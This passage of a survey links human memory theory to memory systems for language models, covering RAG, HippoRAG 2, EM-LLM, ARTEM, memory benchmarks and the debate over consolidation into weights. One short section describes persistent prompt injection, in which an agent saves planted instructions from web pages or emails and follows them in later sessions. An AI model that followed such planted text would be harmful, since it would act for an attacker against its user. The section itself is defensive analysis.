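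### The context as a fast learner

If the context contains the pairs strawberry-red and banana-yellow, followed by the word plum, a language model will usually continue with purple. It has learned the task from two examples without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. In *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025) compared this with learning through gradient updates, which they call in-weight learning.

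One of their tasks used 25 coloured animals, such as a blue alligator, each with its own place on a grid. The colour determined the column and the animal the row, or the other way round. The network saw the places of nine animals and had to work out the other 16. A small transformer that learned only through gradient updates memorised the nine but couldn't place the rest. When the nine came in blocks, with all the animals of one colour first and then one kind of animal in every colour, it also forgot the first block while learning the second. Shuffling the examples prevented the forgetting, as interleaving did in the penguin experiment.

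Russin and colleagues then trained another transformer on 12,000 such tasks, each with its own assignment of places, so that it learned to work out a new grid from nine examples in its context. With its weights frozen, it placed nearly all the unseen animals correctly in tasks that were new to it. It did better when the examples came in blocks than when they were shuffled, because it had trained on blocked examples. The language models Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, which had no special training for the task, also did better with blocks.

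The context can therefore do much of what the theory requires of a fast learner. It takes in new information after one exposure, needs no interleaving, and can't damage what the weights hold. But in-context learning failed when Russin and colleagues rotated the grid by 45 degrees, so that no simple rule linked colour and animal to a place, and the network had to rely on gradient updates instead.

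In another experiment, Russin and colleagues randomly blocked the transformer's attention to some of the examples in its context while it was also learning through gradient updates. The transformer learned more slowly and made more errors, but it remembered the examples better once they were no longer in the context. Errors drive gradient updates, so the better a network is at getting answers from its context, the less its weights change and the less it retains once the context is gone.

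For this reason Russin and colleagues compare the context to working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind, and link it to the prefrontal cortex more than to the hippocampus. HM still had working memory. McClelland drew a broader comparison in *Complementary Learning Systems in Brains and Machines*, a talk at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. According to its abstract, today's AI systems have complementary learning systems "in a sense", and modern Hopfield networks, which retrieve patterns by the same formula as attention, connect them to the brain. But a transformer on its own has no counterpart to the hippocampus's other job of keeping an event after it has left working memory and bringing it back later.

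### Searching for the right record

The usual way to supply that missing part is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, which Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced in 2020. A program cuts documents into passages, and an embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The embedding model does the same to each question, and the program finds the passages whose lists are closest to the question's and puts their text into the context.

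Adding a passage to a store of separate records doesn't alter the others, so the store has no catastrophic interference. Its weak point is search. Comparing the question with each passage in isolation fails when the passage that holds the answer doesn't resemble the question. Cutting text at fixed lengths can split an event in half, and similarity of meaning is a poor guide to when or where something happened. Researchers have drawn on studies of human memory to address all of these problems.

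### HippoRAG and the idea of an index

In 1986 Timothy Teyler and Pascal DiScenna proposed that the neocortex stores the content of an event and the hippocampus stores an index of which neocortical areas were active during it. A cue that reactivates part of the index can then bring back the whole neocortical pattern. HippoRAG, which a group at Ohio State University published in 2024, copies this arrangement. *From RAG to Memory* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2025) describes a second version, HippoRAG 2.

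HippoRAG 2 first has a language model read every passage and extract three-part facts, such as "Erik Hort, born in, Montebello". The phrases become points in a graph, and the facts become links between them. An embedding model also links phrases that mean nearly the same thing. Each passage is also a point in the graph, linked to the phrases it contains. In the brain analogy, the language model corresponds to the neocortex, the embedding model to the parahippocampal region, and the graph to the hippocampal index.

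One test question asks which county Erik Hort's birthplace is in. The passage about Hort gives his birthplace, Montebello, but not the county, and the passage about Montebello doesn't need to mention him. An ordinary search puts Hort's passage first, followed by one on Horton Park in Minnesota and one on Hertfordshire, apparently because the names look alike.

HippoRAG 2 uses the embedding model to find the facts closest to the question, and a language model discards the irrelevant ones. The remaining phrases receive starting scores. The scores then spread along the links by a method called Personalized PageRank, a variant of the algorithm that Google built to rank web pages:

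$$p_{\text{new}} = r\,s + (1-r)\,T\,p$$

Here $p$ holds the current score of every point and $s$ the starting scores. $T$ divides each point's score equally among its neighbours, and $r$ is the share of the score that returns to the starting points at every step. The calculation repeats until the scores settle.

Suppose a graph has three points in a row: Hort, Montebello and Rockland County. All the starting score goes to Hort, and $r$ is one half. The scores settle at about 0.58 for Hort, 0.33 for Montebello and 0.08 for the county. Any point with no path to Hort gets zero. Montebello thus gets a high score even though the question doesn't name it.

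The real system also gives every passage a small starting score based on its similarity to the question. With these scores, Horton Park stays second in the Hort example, but the passage on Montebello moves up to third, high enough to enter the context.

HippoRAG 2's spreading of scores matches the theory more closely than its index does. In the REMERGE model, activity passes back and forth between the separately stored pairs A–B and B–C until A is linked to C. HippoRAG 2 also keeps its records separate and combines them only when a question arrives.

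Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues compared HippoRAG 2 with ordinary search using NV-Embed-v2, the strongest embedding model in their tests. On three sets of questions that require several passages, HippoRAG 2 found more of the needed passages in its top five results, by about 7 points on average (5.0 on MuSiQue, 13.9 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 1.8 on HotpotQA). Its answers improved less, with an F1 score about 4 points higher on average across these three sets and a fourth, LV-Eval. Most of that gain came from 2WikiMultihopQA, where F1 rose from 61.5 to 71.0. The two methods scored about the same on simple questions and on questions about whole novels. The original HippoRAG had done worse than NV-Embed-v2 on average, because it searched by the names in a question and ignored the rest of the wording.

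Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the system and measured how many of the needed passages it still found:

| Version of HippoRAG 2 | Needed passages found in the top five (percent) |
|---|---|
| Complete | 87.1 |
| Without the language model's filter on facts | 86.4 |
| Without passages as points in the graph | 81.0 |
| Matching only the names in the question, as in HippoRAG | 74.6 |
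| Matching the whole question to single phrases | 59.6 |

The filter is named after recognition memory, the ability to tell whether something is familiar, but it added less than one point. The largest gain came from comparing the question with whole facts instead of names, and the paper offers no parallel in the brain for that change. The overall plan, a small linked index that leads to fuller records, comes from indexing theory. In Teyler and DiScenna's account, the index points into the neocortex, which holds the content, whereas HippoRAG's index points to text stored outside the language model, whose weights hold nothing of the event.

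### EM-LLM and the edges of an event

EM-LLM, which Zafeirios Fountas and colleagues published in 2024, addresses where one record should end and the next begin. Psychologists have found that people watching a film or hearing a story divide it into events, and that they tend to perceive a boundary when something happens that they did not predict. A language model constantly predicts the next token, so it produces a measure of surprise as a by-product. The surprise of a token is

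$$-\log_2 P(\text{token} \mid \text{preceding text})$$

EM-LLM marks a possible boundary wherever surprise rises well above its recent average. For example, suppose recent tokens have an average surprise of 3 bits with a standard deviation of 2, and the threshold is one standard deviation above the average, or 5 bits. A token to which the model gave a probability of one in a hundred has a surprise of 6.6 bits and marks a possible boundary, while a token with a probability of one in ten has a surprise of 3.3 bits and does not. EM-LLM then shifts the boundary slightly so that the tokens within each event are more similar to one another than to those outside it.

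EM-LLM stores the model's keys and values for each event, as EpMAN does for its passages. It retrieves the events whose keys best match the current query, along with events close to them in time. This imitates human recall, in which someone who has just remembered one item on a list tends to remember a nearby item next.

EM-LLM needs no extra training. In the version published in 2025, it consistently beat InfLLM, a similar system that cuts text into blocks of equal length, and it beat ordinary RAG on a wide range of tasks. It could also search texts of ten million tokens, and its boundaries tended to match the places where people perceive a new event. But its gain over InfLLM was modest, at 4.3 percent overall in the 2024 version on LongBench, a collection of tests with long texts. Most of what EM-LLM can do therefore comes from retrieving stored text, which InfLLM also does. EM-LLM's rules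 for cutting text and fetching neighbours both come from psychological research on events and recall, so studies of human memory shaped its design more specifically than they shaped HippoRAG's. CLS doesn't specify either rule.

### ARTEM and the time and place of an event

*ARTEM* (Tan, Subagdja and Tan, 2026) stores each event in four parts: when it happened, where, who or what was involved, and what took place. A language model extracts these from each chapter of a text. The time becomes a number between 0 and 1, and an embedding model turns each of the other three parts into a list of 384 numbers.

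A question may supply only some of the headings. ARTEM compares each one it supplies with the same heading in every stored event, using the score

$$m = \frac{\sum_i \min(I_i, w_i)}{\sum_i I_i}$$

where $I$ is the cue and $w$ is the stored list. If the cue were (0.8, 0.2) and the stored list (0.6, 0.4), the score would be (0.6 + 0.2) / 1 = 0.8. ARTEM retrieves an event only if every score reaches a threshold called the vigilance, which is 1 for time, 0.99 for place and entities, and 0.98 for content. An event with a score of 0.8 would be rejected. If no event passes, the language model receives nothing from memory and can answer that it doesn't know. When storing events, ARTEM sets the vigilance to 1 for all four headings, so anything short of an exact match gets a record of its own. This does the job of pattern separation.

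Vigilance comes from adaptive resonance theory, which Stephen Grossberg developed to explain how a network can keep learning without losing what it has already learned. CLS addresses the same problem with a second, slower learner. In adaptive resonance theory, the network compares each new input with its existing categories and starts a new category if none matches closely enough.

Tan and colleagues tested ARTEM on an artificial book of 200 chapters and about 103,000 tokens. Each question asked for all the events that matched a cue, and the number of matches ranged from none to more than six. F1 here combines how many of the right events an answer includes with how many of its events are right, but it doesn't penalise extra wrong events once an answer lists more events than there are to find.

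| Number of matching events | ARTEM | Ordinary RAG with GPT-4o mini | Whole book in GPT-4o's context | GPT-4o mini fine-tuned on the book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| One | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Two | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Three to five | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Six or more | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.19 |

ARTEM was very good at recognising when nothing in the book fitted the question, but it did worse than ordinary RAG when several events fitted. The fine-tuned model illustrates what happens when a slow learner has to record single events. It did well when a question had exactly one answer but invented an answer every time there was none.

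ARTEM's clearest advantage was in listing events in order. It scored 0.585, and its memory component scored 0.644 without a language model to write the answer. The best model that had the whole book in its context, Gemini 2 Pro, scored 0.290, and GPT-4o scored 0.204. Sorting records by a stored number is easier than working out the order from 200 chapters of text.

There are several reasons for caution. ARTEM answered only 548 of the 600 questions. Tan and colleagues dropped 50 because they exceeded a 512-token limit, mostly ones with many matching events. The chronological result is based on 56 questions about a single invented book. The competing models date from 2024 and early 2025, and all have much stronger successors.

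In *eMEM*, Rasheed and Kabtoul (2026) describe a robot memory that stores each observation with its position and time, so that the robot can search by meaning, location or date. They cite CLS for the later stages, in which a language model summarises groups of observations and the system eventually deletes the originals. These stages change only the stored text, not the language model's weights.

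Rasheed and Kabtoul also found that eMEM's search misses more records as the store grows, even when every record is kept intact. Like many such systems, eMEM uses an approximate method that doesn't compare the question with every record. At its default setting, it found 89 percent of the ten nearest records among 1,000, but only 34 percent among 10,000 and 6 percent among 100,000. A slower setting raised the figure at 100,000 to 21 percent. The test used random lists of numbers, which are harder to search than real text.

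### What retrieval can do that training cannot

In the 1995 theory, the brain's fast store serves mainly to protect existing knowledge from interference. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, including McClelland, propose another benefit in *Latent learning* (2025). They argue that training stores information in a form suited to the task at hand, whereas an intact record can later be used in ways nobody had in mind when it was made.

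The title refers to experiments with rats from the 1920s to the 1940s. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water they passed in a maze. When they later returned hungry or thirsty, they went straight to the right place, which showed they had learned the locations before they needed them. Damage to the hippocampus and nearby areas prevents some forms of this latent learning but not others.

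Language models often fail at something similar. A model trained on "Plato taught Aristotle" can answer "Whom did Plato teach?" but may not be able to answer "Who taught Aristotle?" Researchers named this the reversal curse in 2023. If the sentence is in the context, the same model answers both questions easily.

Lampinen and colleagues studied the problem in transformers they trained from scratch, so that they knew exactly what each model had seen. They invented 1,000 entities and 20 relations, each with a reverse. If dax are fiercer than fep, for example, then fep are meeker than dax. The training data contained 20,000 facts in the forward direction and the reverse of all but 200 of them. In one eighth of the training examples, a fact and its reverse appeared together.

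The trained model could repeat the 200 remaining facts in the forward direction, and it could reverse them correctly when the forward version was in its context. Otherwise, it got almost none of the reversals right, although it had seen 19,800 other facts in both directions.

In another test, the model learned 4,096 codebooks, each assigning a code symbol to each of 40 input symbols. The training data included the full codebooks and many exercises in using them. For some codebooks, certain symbols appeared in the definition but never in an exercise, either from memory or with the definition at hand. The model could recite the definitions and could encode those symbols when the codebook was in its context, but it could not combine these abilities to encode them from memory.

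Lampinen and colleagues then added retrieval, putting at least one relevant record into the model's context during training and testing. Most tests also included some irrelevant records. With retrieval, the model did very well on the questions it had previously failed in both tasks.

The model needed the relevant record to improve. When the program supplied only irrelevant records, the model was no better at reversals than before. Training without retrieval on much larger batches of examples didn't help either.

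The model also had to learn how to use the record it retrieved. When Lampinen and colleagues removed the training examples in which a fact and its reverse appeared together, success on the held-out reversals fell to about 12 percent, even with perfect retrieval. Success in the codebook task fell to about 6 percent without comparable examples. In both cases the model still did well on ordinary questions. The fast store therefore depends on the slow learner, whose weights must be trained to use retrieved records. Large language models learn this skill from the wide variety of text they train on.

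On a larger set of invented facts about categories, retrieval helped less. If most birds have wings, a model can guess that eagles do without having read it, and the model without retrieval did fairly well on questions like this. When Lampinen and colleagues chose questions that ruled out such guesses, both models did worse, and retrieval had a clearer but still modest advantage. They suspect this data set had too few examples that taught the model to use its context.

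The mazes came closest to the original experiments with rats. Each maze contained 20 objects. The model trained to reach 15 of them but never the other five, which it often passed on the way. Retrieval clearly improved its success in reaching those five, both when it learned by trial and error and when it copied ideal routes. Even so, it did much worse than on the objects it had trained to reach. Reaching a new target requires a long series of correct moves, while reversing a fact takes one step. When the model learned from ideal routes, the retrieved records also had to start near its current position, which a real memory could not guarantee. When it learned by trial and error, cutting the number of training mazes from 3,072 to 100 largely removed the ability, even with retrieval.

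All these results depend on what Lampinen and colleagues call an oracle, which always supplied the relevant record. Their experiments therefore measure how useful a memory would be if its search never failed, and they say that they set the problem of search aside. Real systems fall well short of perfect search. On MuSiQue, the top five passages HippoRAG 2 retrieved included about 75 percent of those it needed.

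Another remedy is to have a model write out the reversed facts and other implications in advance and then train on them. This avoids the search, but somebody has to guess which implications will matter. With an intact record, nobody has to decide that until the question arrives.

### Testing memory over many conversations

Most of the tests so far use fixed collections of text. An assistant that talks with the same person for months has a harder task, because plans change and people correct themselves. Two tests from 2024 became the standard for such systems. LoCoMo, by Adyasha Maharana and colleagues, consists of long conversations, each between two invented people and spread over up to 35 sessions. Language models wrote the conversations from made-up life stories, and people checked and edited them. The questions cover single facts, facts that must be combined across sessions, dates and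 the order of events, and things that were never mentioned.

LongMemEval, by Di Wu and colleagues, has 500 questions about a user's past chats with an assistant. Some ask for information that the user later changed, and some have no answer in the chats. Commercial assistants and models with long contexts scored about 30 percent lower when they had to remember information across many sessions. The chats in the shorter version total about 115,000 tokens, and LoCoMo's conversations average about 9,000. Many current models can read that much at once, so a system can score well on these tests without a separate memory.

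Both tests mainly report the share of right answers. Two systems with the same score can fail in opposite ways, one by clinging to old information and the other by accepting every new claim. Ding and Wu (2026), in *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms*, separated these failures by adapting four kinds of psychology experiment:

- **Interference.** This is the AB-AC experiment that McCloskey and Cohen gave their network. A fact changes, a similar but irrelevant fact appears, and the system has to give both the current and the earlier value.
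- **Misinformation.** A later statement contradicts a fact, and the system has to judge whether the source is reliable enough to change it.
- **Consolidation strength.** A fact that the conversation has confirmed several times meets a weak challenge, which should not overturn it.
- **Reconsolidation.** In animals, recalling a memory can briefly make it easier to change. Here the conversation brings up an old fact just before new evidence arrives, and the system should still accept only good evidence.

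They wrote 56 short histories, 14 of each kind, with four questions about each. Six memory systems processed each history one session at a time. The same language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then answered the questions from what each system had stored, so differences in the scores came from the memories. For comparison, the model answered with the full history in its context and with ordinary RAG.

| System | All questions | Accepts valid changes | Resists unreliable ones | Recalls the earlier value | Recalls the source |
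|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 88.4 | 91.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 64.5 |
| Cognee | 81.7 | 75.0 | 88.4 | 96 | 64.5 |
| LangMem | 65.2 | 63.4 | 67.0 | 68 | 46.8 |
| Graphiti | 62.5 | 58.9 | 66.1 | 96 | 41.9 |
| MemoryOS | 60.3 | 54.5 | 66.1 | 89 | 33.9 |
| Mem0 | 41.5 | 28.6 | 54.5 | 71 | 17.7 |
| Complete history in context | 88.8 | not reported | not reported | 100 | 66.1 |
| Ordinary RAG | 68.3 | not reported | not reported | 75 | 64.5 |

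*(All figures are percentages of right answers.)*

Only A-MEM, which stores linked notes, did nearly as well as reading the complete history. Cognee was more conservative and missed a quarter of the valid changes. LangMem and Graphiti had almost the same overall score, but Graphiti, which stores dated facts in a graph, recalled earlier values far more reliably, while LangMem did better on current ones.

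Interference was the hardest of the four experiments for the strongest systems. Even with the complete history in its context, the language model got only 82 percent right. Unlike McCloskey and Cohen's network, a store of separate records can keep both the old fact and the new one, but the system must still determine which of two similar records answers the question. Psychologists have studied this kind of interference between similar memories in people for decades.

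The systems were worst at recalling where information came from. Ding and Wu checked each of these errors by hand to see whether the stored memory lacked the source or the system had overlooked it. Each of the six systems overlooked between six and nine sources, but the number of missing sources ranged from one for Cognee and two for A-MEM to 20 for Mem0, which reduces conversations to short extracted facts. A system that stores a summary instead of the episode keeps the fact but loses the occasion on which it was learned, so in the theory's terms its memory is semantic.

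Ding and Wu describe their collection as a diagnostic tool, not a ranking. The collection is small, and a language model wrote part of the dialogue. The overall scores of LangMem, Graphiti and MemoryOS are too close to rank them. When a weaker language model answered the questions from the same stored memories, most scores fell, including A-MEM's, to 72.8 percent, but the order of the systems hardly changed.

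In some histories, the evidence for a change is split between two sessions, for example with the reason in one and the new value in the other. Ordinary RAG got 79 percent of questions right when the evidence was in one place and 29 percent when it was split. Adding the order of the sessions to the records raised the second figure only to 33 percent. When Ding and Wu supplied exactly the relevant sessions, as Lampinen and colleagues had done with their oracle, the same language model got 90 percent of the split questions right, so it could combine the evidence, but the search rarely found both halves.

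## The dispute over whether a store without consolidation is learning

EpMAN, HippoRAG 2 and most of the other memory systems described so far never change the language model's weights. In *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026) argue that such a system has only the fast-learning half of complementary learning systems. The amnesic patient HM had roughly the opposite problem, since he kept many old memories but could form almost no new memories of facts or events.

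### A better notebook or a better model

Xu and colleagues write about agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task in many steps, for example by searching documents and filling in forms. What an agent does depends on the model's weights, $\theta$, and on its context, $C$. Training changes $\theta$. Retrieved passages, saved notes and stored code change $C$. If an agent only ever changes $C$, its weights after any number of sessions are the ones it started with:

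$$\theta_t = \theta_0$$

They compare the store to a diary, because a lesson written in a diary helps only when the writer looks it up, while an absorbed lesson is always available. They also cite a 1981 study in which physics novices grouped problems by surface features, such as an inclined plane, while experts grouped them by principle, such as the conservation of energy. They say that an agent with frozen weights remains a novice even as its store grows.

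Critics who deny that a store without consolidation is learning concede that retrieval was the right choice for products, that a frozen model can reason well about what it retrieves, and that the agent as a whole may improve substantially. But without the store, the model is exactly as it was. No experiment could refute this, because it follows from the meaning of frozen weights.

The comparison with the brain also settles less than it seems to. In the 1995 theory, a person's memory of yesterday depends on the hippocampus, and in multiple trace theory a detailed memory always will. Nobody concludes that the person has learned nothing, because the hippocampus is part of the person. Letta, a company that makes memory software for agents, applies the same reasoning to machines in its essay *Continual Learning*. It defines an agent as its weights and context together, so changing either can be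 learning. Xu and colleagues' claim about performance is easier to test.

### The theorem

Suppose a domain has $k$ concepts and the task is to combine any two of them correctly. The concepts might be 100 drugs, and the task might be to predict how two of them interact. The number of pairs is

$$N = \frac{k(k-1)}{2}$$

which for 100 drugs is 4,950. The agent has stored the right answers for $n$ pairs, and the theorem generously assumes that it always gets those right. For the remaining pairs, it retrieves some stored examples and the frozen model works out an answer from them. The central assumption is that its accuracy on these unseen pairs never exceeds some ceiling $a$, whichever examples it reads. Its overall accuracy is then at most

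$$\frac{n}{N} + \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)a$$

To reach a target accuracy $T$, it must therefore store at least

$$n \ge \frac{T-a}{1-a}\,N$$

pairs. If the model gets half of the unseen pairs right and the target is 90 percent, the fraction is 0.8 and the agent must store 3,960 pairs. It gets those right, plus half of the other 990, which makes 4,455, or 90 percent of 4,950. With a ceiling of 80 percent, it needs 2,475 pairs. If the frozen model already reaches 90 percent on unseen pairs, the theorem doesn't apply.

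The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of concepts. With 1,000 concepts and a ceiling of 50 percent, the agent would need 399,600 stored pairs.

Xu and colleagues compare this with a learner that extracts the rule behind the answers. The number of examples it needs depends on how varied the possible rules are, not directly on how many pairs there are. Suppose the true rule is one of a million candidates and the learner picks any candidate that fits all its examples. By a textbook result, about 170 random examples then give it a 95 percent chance of being right on at least 90 percent of pairs.

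Their worked example is a rule that multiplies two numbers, adds an unknown constant and takes the remainder after division by a prime. Suppose the prime is 101 and, in one example, 7 and 20 combine to give 50. The product of 7 and 20 is 140, which leaves a remainder of 39, so the constant is 11. Knowing the constant is enough to work out the answer for every other pair.

But a frozen model could also work out the rule from that example, provided it knew the rule's form and could do the arithmetic. Xu and colleagues assume that frozen models are bad at this arithmetic, which is no longer a safe assumption. The learner in the theorem also starts with the right family of rules, and the proof does not show that gradient updates to a language model would search that family well. Lampinen and colleagues' transformers needed retrieval to reverse a fact they had seen in only one direction.

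The gap therefore depends on the ceiling. If the answers follow no rule, a model can only guess on unseen pairs, so with four possible outcomes the ceiling is 25%, but training would not help with those pairs either. Xu and colleagues have corrected an earlier version of the argument, in which a gap was guaranteed for domains that do follow rules. They now say that the ceiling has to be measured unless the candidate rules differ on a substantial share of pairs and the context contains too few examples to identify the right rule.

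The case for training is strongest under this last condition. A retrieval system might show the model five examples at a time from a store of 500, while training can draw on all of them. A system could also get around this limit by working through the 500 examples between tasks and writing down the rule it finds.

### Raising the ceiling

The most direct reply to the theorem is that models can infer rules from what they read. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 11 models with about 600 million to 70 billion weights. Each prompt gave two relationships among three entities, such as who was older than whom, and asked about one that followed from them. The larger models reliably inferred the unstated relationship in most of the 14 settings and did equally well with new names. However, these kinds of relationship were familiar, so the result is stronger evidence that models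 can apply known rules to new cases than that they can discover unfamiliar rules.

*CL-bench* (2026) tests something closer to the theorem's assumption. Its 1,899 tasks require knowledge that the model can only get from its context. According to Epoch AI's *CL-bench* page, this includes fictional legal systems and the rules of invented games. The best model in the original paper, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 percent. This is weak evidence of a low ceiling, because a task counts as solved only if the answer meets all of its criteria, about 17 on average. A model that met each criterion 92 percent of the time, independently of the others, would solve about a quarter of the tasks. GPT-5.1 is also several generations old.

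Xu and colleagues accept that models can infer rules in context and that better prompting helps, such as having the model solve simpler parts of a problem first. They also accept that longer contexts can raise the limit on performance, though they cite a study in which models with 128,000-token context windows stopped benefiting from additional text after about 20,000 tokens. They agree that a general rule or a program can work well as stored text. In each case, they reply that the model loses the ability once the text is no longer in its context.

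Some systems train the component that chooses which records to fetch while keeping the language model frozen. Xu and colleagues count this training as a form of learning if it uses the agent's own experience, because it makes a lasting change to the system. By that standard, an agent can learn without any change to its language model's weights.

### Experiments with records and weights

Xu and colleagues did not test both kinds of system with the same examples and computing budget. They rely on comparisons by others and say the results depend on the task.

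Those who favor storing experience in weights present *ParamMem* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) as the most direct evidence. Yao, Chen and colleagues trained a second model to list the mistakes someone might make on a problem, and the main model read this list before answering. With Llama 3.1 8B as the main model, this method scored higher than a store of earlier solutions on the programming test HumanEval (82.9 against 79.6 percent) but lower on competition mathematics (68.0 against 73.0). Using both raised the mathematics score to 75.5. The main model's weights never changed, so the experiment compared two ways of filling its context.

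Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, asked older models with seven billion weights about events from 2024, after their training data ended. Mistral 7B scored 27.6 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Its score rose to 32.0 percent with further training on articles about the events, 65.4 percent with retrieval, and 81.3 percent with training on questions and answers. But the training questions came from the same passages as the test questions, so the highest score is weak evidence that the model can handle unseen combinations of facts.

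A household simulation called ALFWorld provides a better test. Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, trained models on some types of task, such as cleaning an object, and tested them on others, such as heating one. The stored records were complete runs through earlier tasks. These are the success rates for Ministral 3 8B:

| Version of the model | Trained types of task | New types of task |
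|---|---|---|
| Frozen, reads two records | 54.8% | 47.5% |
| Trained, reads no records | 98.6% | 34.4% |
| Trained without records, reads them when tested | 97.3% | 67.2% |
| Trained to use records | 97.3% | 88.5% |

The frozen model with records beat the trained model without them on the new types, but its store contained runs through those types, which the trained model had never seen. When the store held only the types used in training, the frozen model succeeded on about 11 percent of the new ones. With comparable experience, the trained weights generalised better. Retrieval did better when examples of the new types were available, because the model could use them immediately.

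The model trained to use records could learn even from failure. When Ferraz and colleagues gave it records of failed first attempts at 61 new ALFWorld tasks, it did substantially better the second time. The same method reduced performance in a simulation of school science experiments.

The best empirical defence of frozen weights comes from a company that makes a memory system. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave agents 97 simulated bank customer requests, four times each. After each attempt, the agent wrote a short rule about what to do in that situation. All the agents could also search the bank's policy documents.

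Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4 percent of attempts without the memory. With the memory, it succeeded in 10.3 percent when it learned only whether it had succeeded, and in 17.0 percent when it also saw the correct actions after a failure. With the same corrections, Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 24.8 to 39.7 percent. Each model also improved by reading the rules the other had written.

The agents faced the same requests repeatedly, so they might simply have been storing answers. Tablan and colleagues reply that the simulated customer behaved differently each time, and that rules useful to a different model must be fairly general. They acknowledge that they did not test unseen types of request, and one of their results suggests little transfer between requests. All 97 requests came up once before any was repeated, so the agents could apply rules learned from earlier requests to later ones. Yet both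 models did about as well in this first round as without the memory. Tablan and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark, whose requests mostly depend on unrelated rules.

None of these experiments meets the standard that Xu and colleagues set. They say their performance claim would be false in any domain where a frozen system, given the same experience and resources, consistently matched a self-updating one on new combinations of concepts. They propose showing agents concepts one at a time over many sessions and then testing combinations. They would compare stored episodes, stored summaries of rules, consolidation and a mixture of these, measuring accuracy with and without the stored text. Only the accuracy with the text can refute their claim, because a frozen model without its store necessarily returns to its original accuracy.

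### Checking, deleting and planting

Even if training generalised better, a developer might prefer records because they are easier to manage.

| | Records in a store | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Checking what the agent learned | Anyone with access can read it | Testers must infer it from behaviour |
| Deleting one item | Erase the record and any summaries based on it | No simple way to remove one example's effect |
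| Undoing a mistake | Restore an earlier version of the text | Restore an earlier copy of the weights, if one exists |
| Privacy | Each user can have a separate store | Shared weights may reveal one user's data to another |
| Moving to a new model | The text still works | The new model must learn it again |
| Planted instructions | One saved instruction can affect later sessions | An instruction must first get into the training data |

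The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) stresses that an edit to the weights leaves no record of which fact it overwrote. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends that agents test and summarise experience in an external store before any of it reaches the weights.

Readable text is also a vulnerability. A web page or email can contain instructions that an agent mistakes for its user's. Without a lasting store, the damage usually ends with the session. An agent that saves what it reads may retrieve the instruction weeks later and follow it again. Xu and colleagues estimate the risk with a simple formula. If each contact with outside content has a probability $p$ of leaving such an instruction in the store, the chance of at least one after $m$ contacts is

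$$1-(1-p)^m$$

If the probability is one in a thousand per contact, the cumulative probability reaches 63 percent after 1,000 contacts. The formula assumes that nobody filters or deletes anything, so it is more useful for showing why stores need checks than for estimating how often attacks succeed.

A planted instruction can affect the weights only if it enters training. Consolidation would make that possible, and the effect could then reach every user and be much harder to remove. Xu and colleagues therefore don't rank either the store or consolidation as safer overall. They recommend recording where each training example came from, keeping old versions of the model, and blocking any update that makes it worse on tests. They also recommend keeping personal or temporary information in the store and putting lasting updates in small sets of extra weights that developers can switch off.

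### The case for both

The forum essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that context and stored memories can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* considers the same possibility but warns that learning from context may only recombine what the model can already represent.

On Snorkel AI's Continual Learning Bench, which tests agents on sequences of related tasks, the top-ranked system was Claude Sonnet 4.6 using only its accumulated context. GPT-5.4 scored 0.189 this way and 0.148 with the memory product Mem0, so a dedicated store doesn't always improve on keeping the history. Letta reports in its later essay *Towards Agents That Learn* that models use their context very well but don't reliably write notes that will help with future tasks, so a long-lived store can deteriorate.

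Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026) argue for combining the two kinds of learning in *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents*. Their proposed agent has a core model that holds general knowledge and skills, a small working memory for the current task, and a long-term memory for facts and events. While working, the agent retrieves what it needs into working memory and saves what may be useful later. In occasional quiet periods, it trains the core model by replaying the long-term memory, which it also compresses and partly discards. They explicitly compare this design to the hippocampus and neocortex.

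Dorovatas and colleagues reject relying on context alone because long contexts take a lot of compute to process, models reason less well as contexts grow, and a frozen model can't adapt to fundamental changes in its environment. They also reject relying on weight updates alone, because frequent updates take a lot of compute and cause forgetting. Updating rarely, with a store to replay from, should reduce that forgetting. They want the updates to improve skills instead of memorising episodes, and suggest training on compressed experience, confining changes to the relevant parts of the network, and using methods in which the model learns from its own attempts. Methods of this last kind have caused less forgetting than training on supplied answers. They have proposed this system but not built it.

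Their case does not depend on Xu and colleagues' theorem. They treat learning from context as real learning, and their case would hold even if frozen models generalised well from stored examples, because consolidation would still save computation. An agent that reads 2,000 tokens of notes before each of 10,000 tasks processes 20 million tokens of notes, whereas it would need to train on the content of the notes only occasionally.

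*Learning, Fast and Slow* also reports that updating the context and the weights together needed as little as a third as many training examples as updating the weights alone, and caused less forgetting. Letta expects agents to eventually move stored memories into weights too, mainly for efficiency. It would keep the text and use it to generate new training examples, so that each replacement model could be trained on the agent's memories.

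## Attempts to add consolidation to language models

Other groups have built parts of the kind of system that Dorovatas and colleagues propose. Several make much the same criticism as Xu and colleagues, that an agent with frozen weights has only a fast learner. In complementary learning systems theory, consolidation means that the slow learner takes in new material through many small changes while still being exposed to old material. Most of the new systems consolidate only in a looser sense. Some rewrite stored text, some move content between internal memories, and some change the model's weights.

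### Rewriting the stored text

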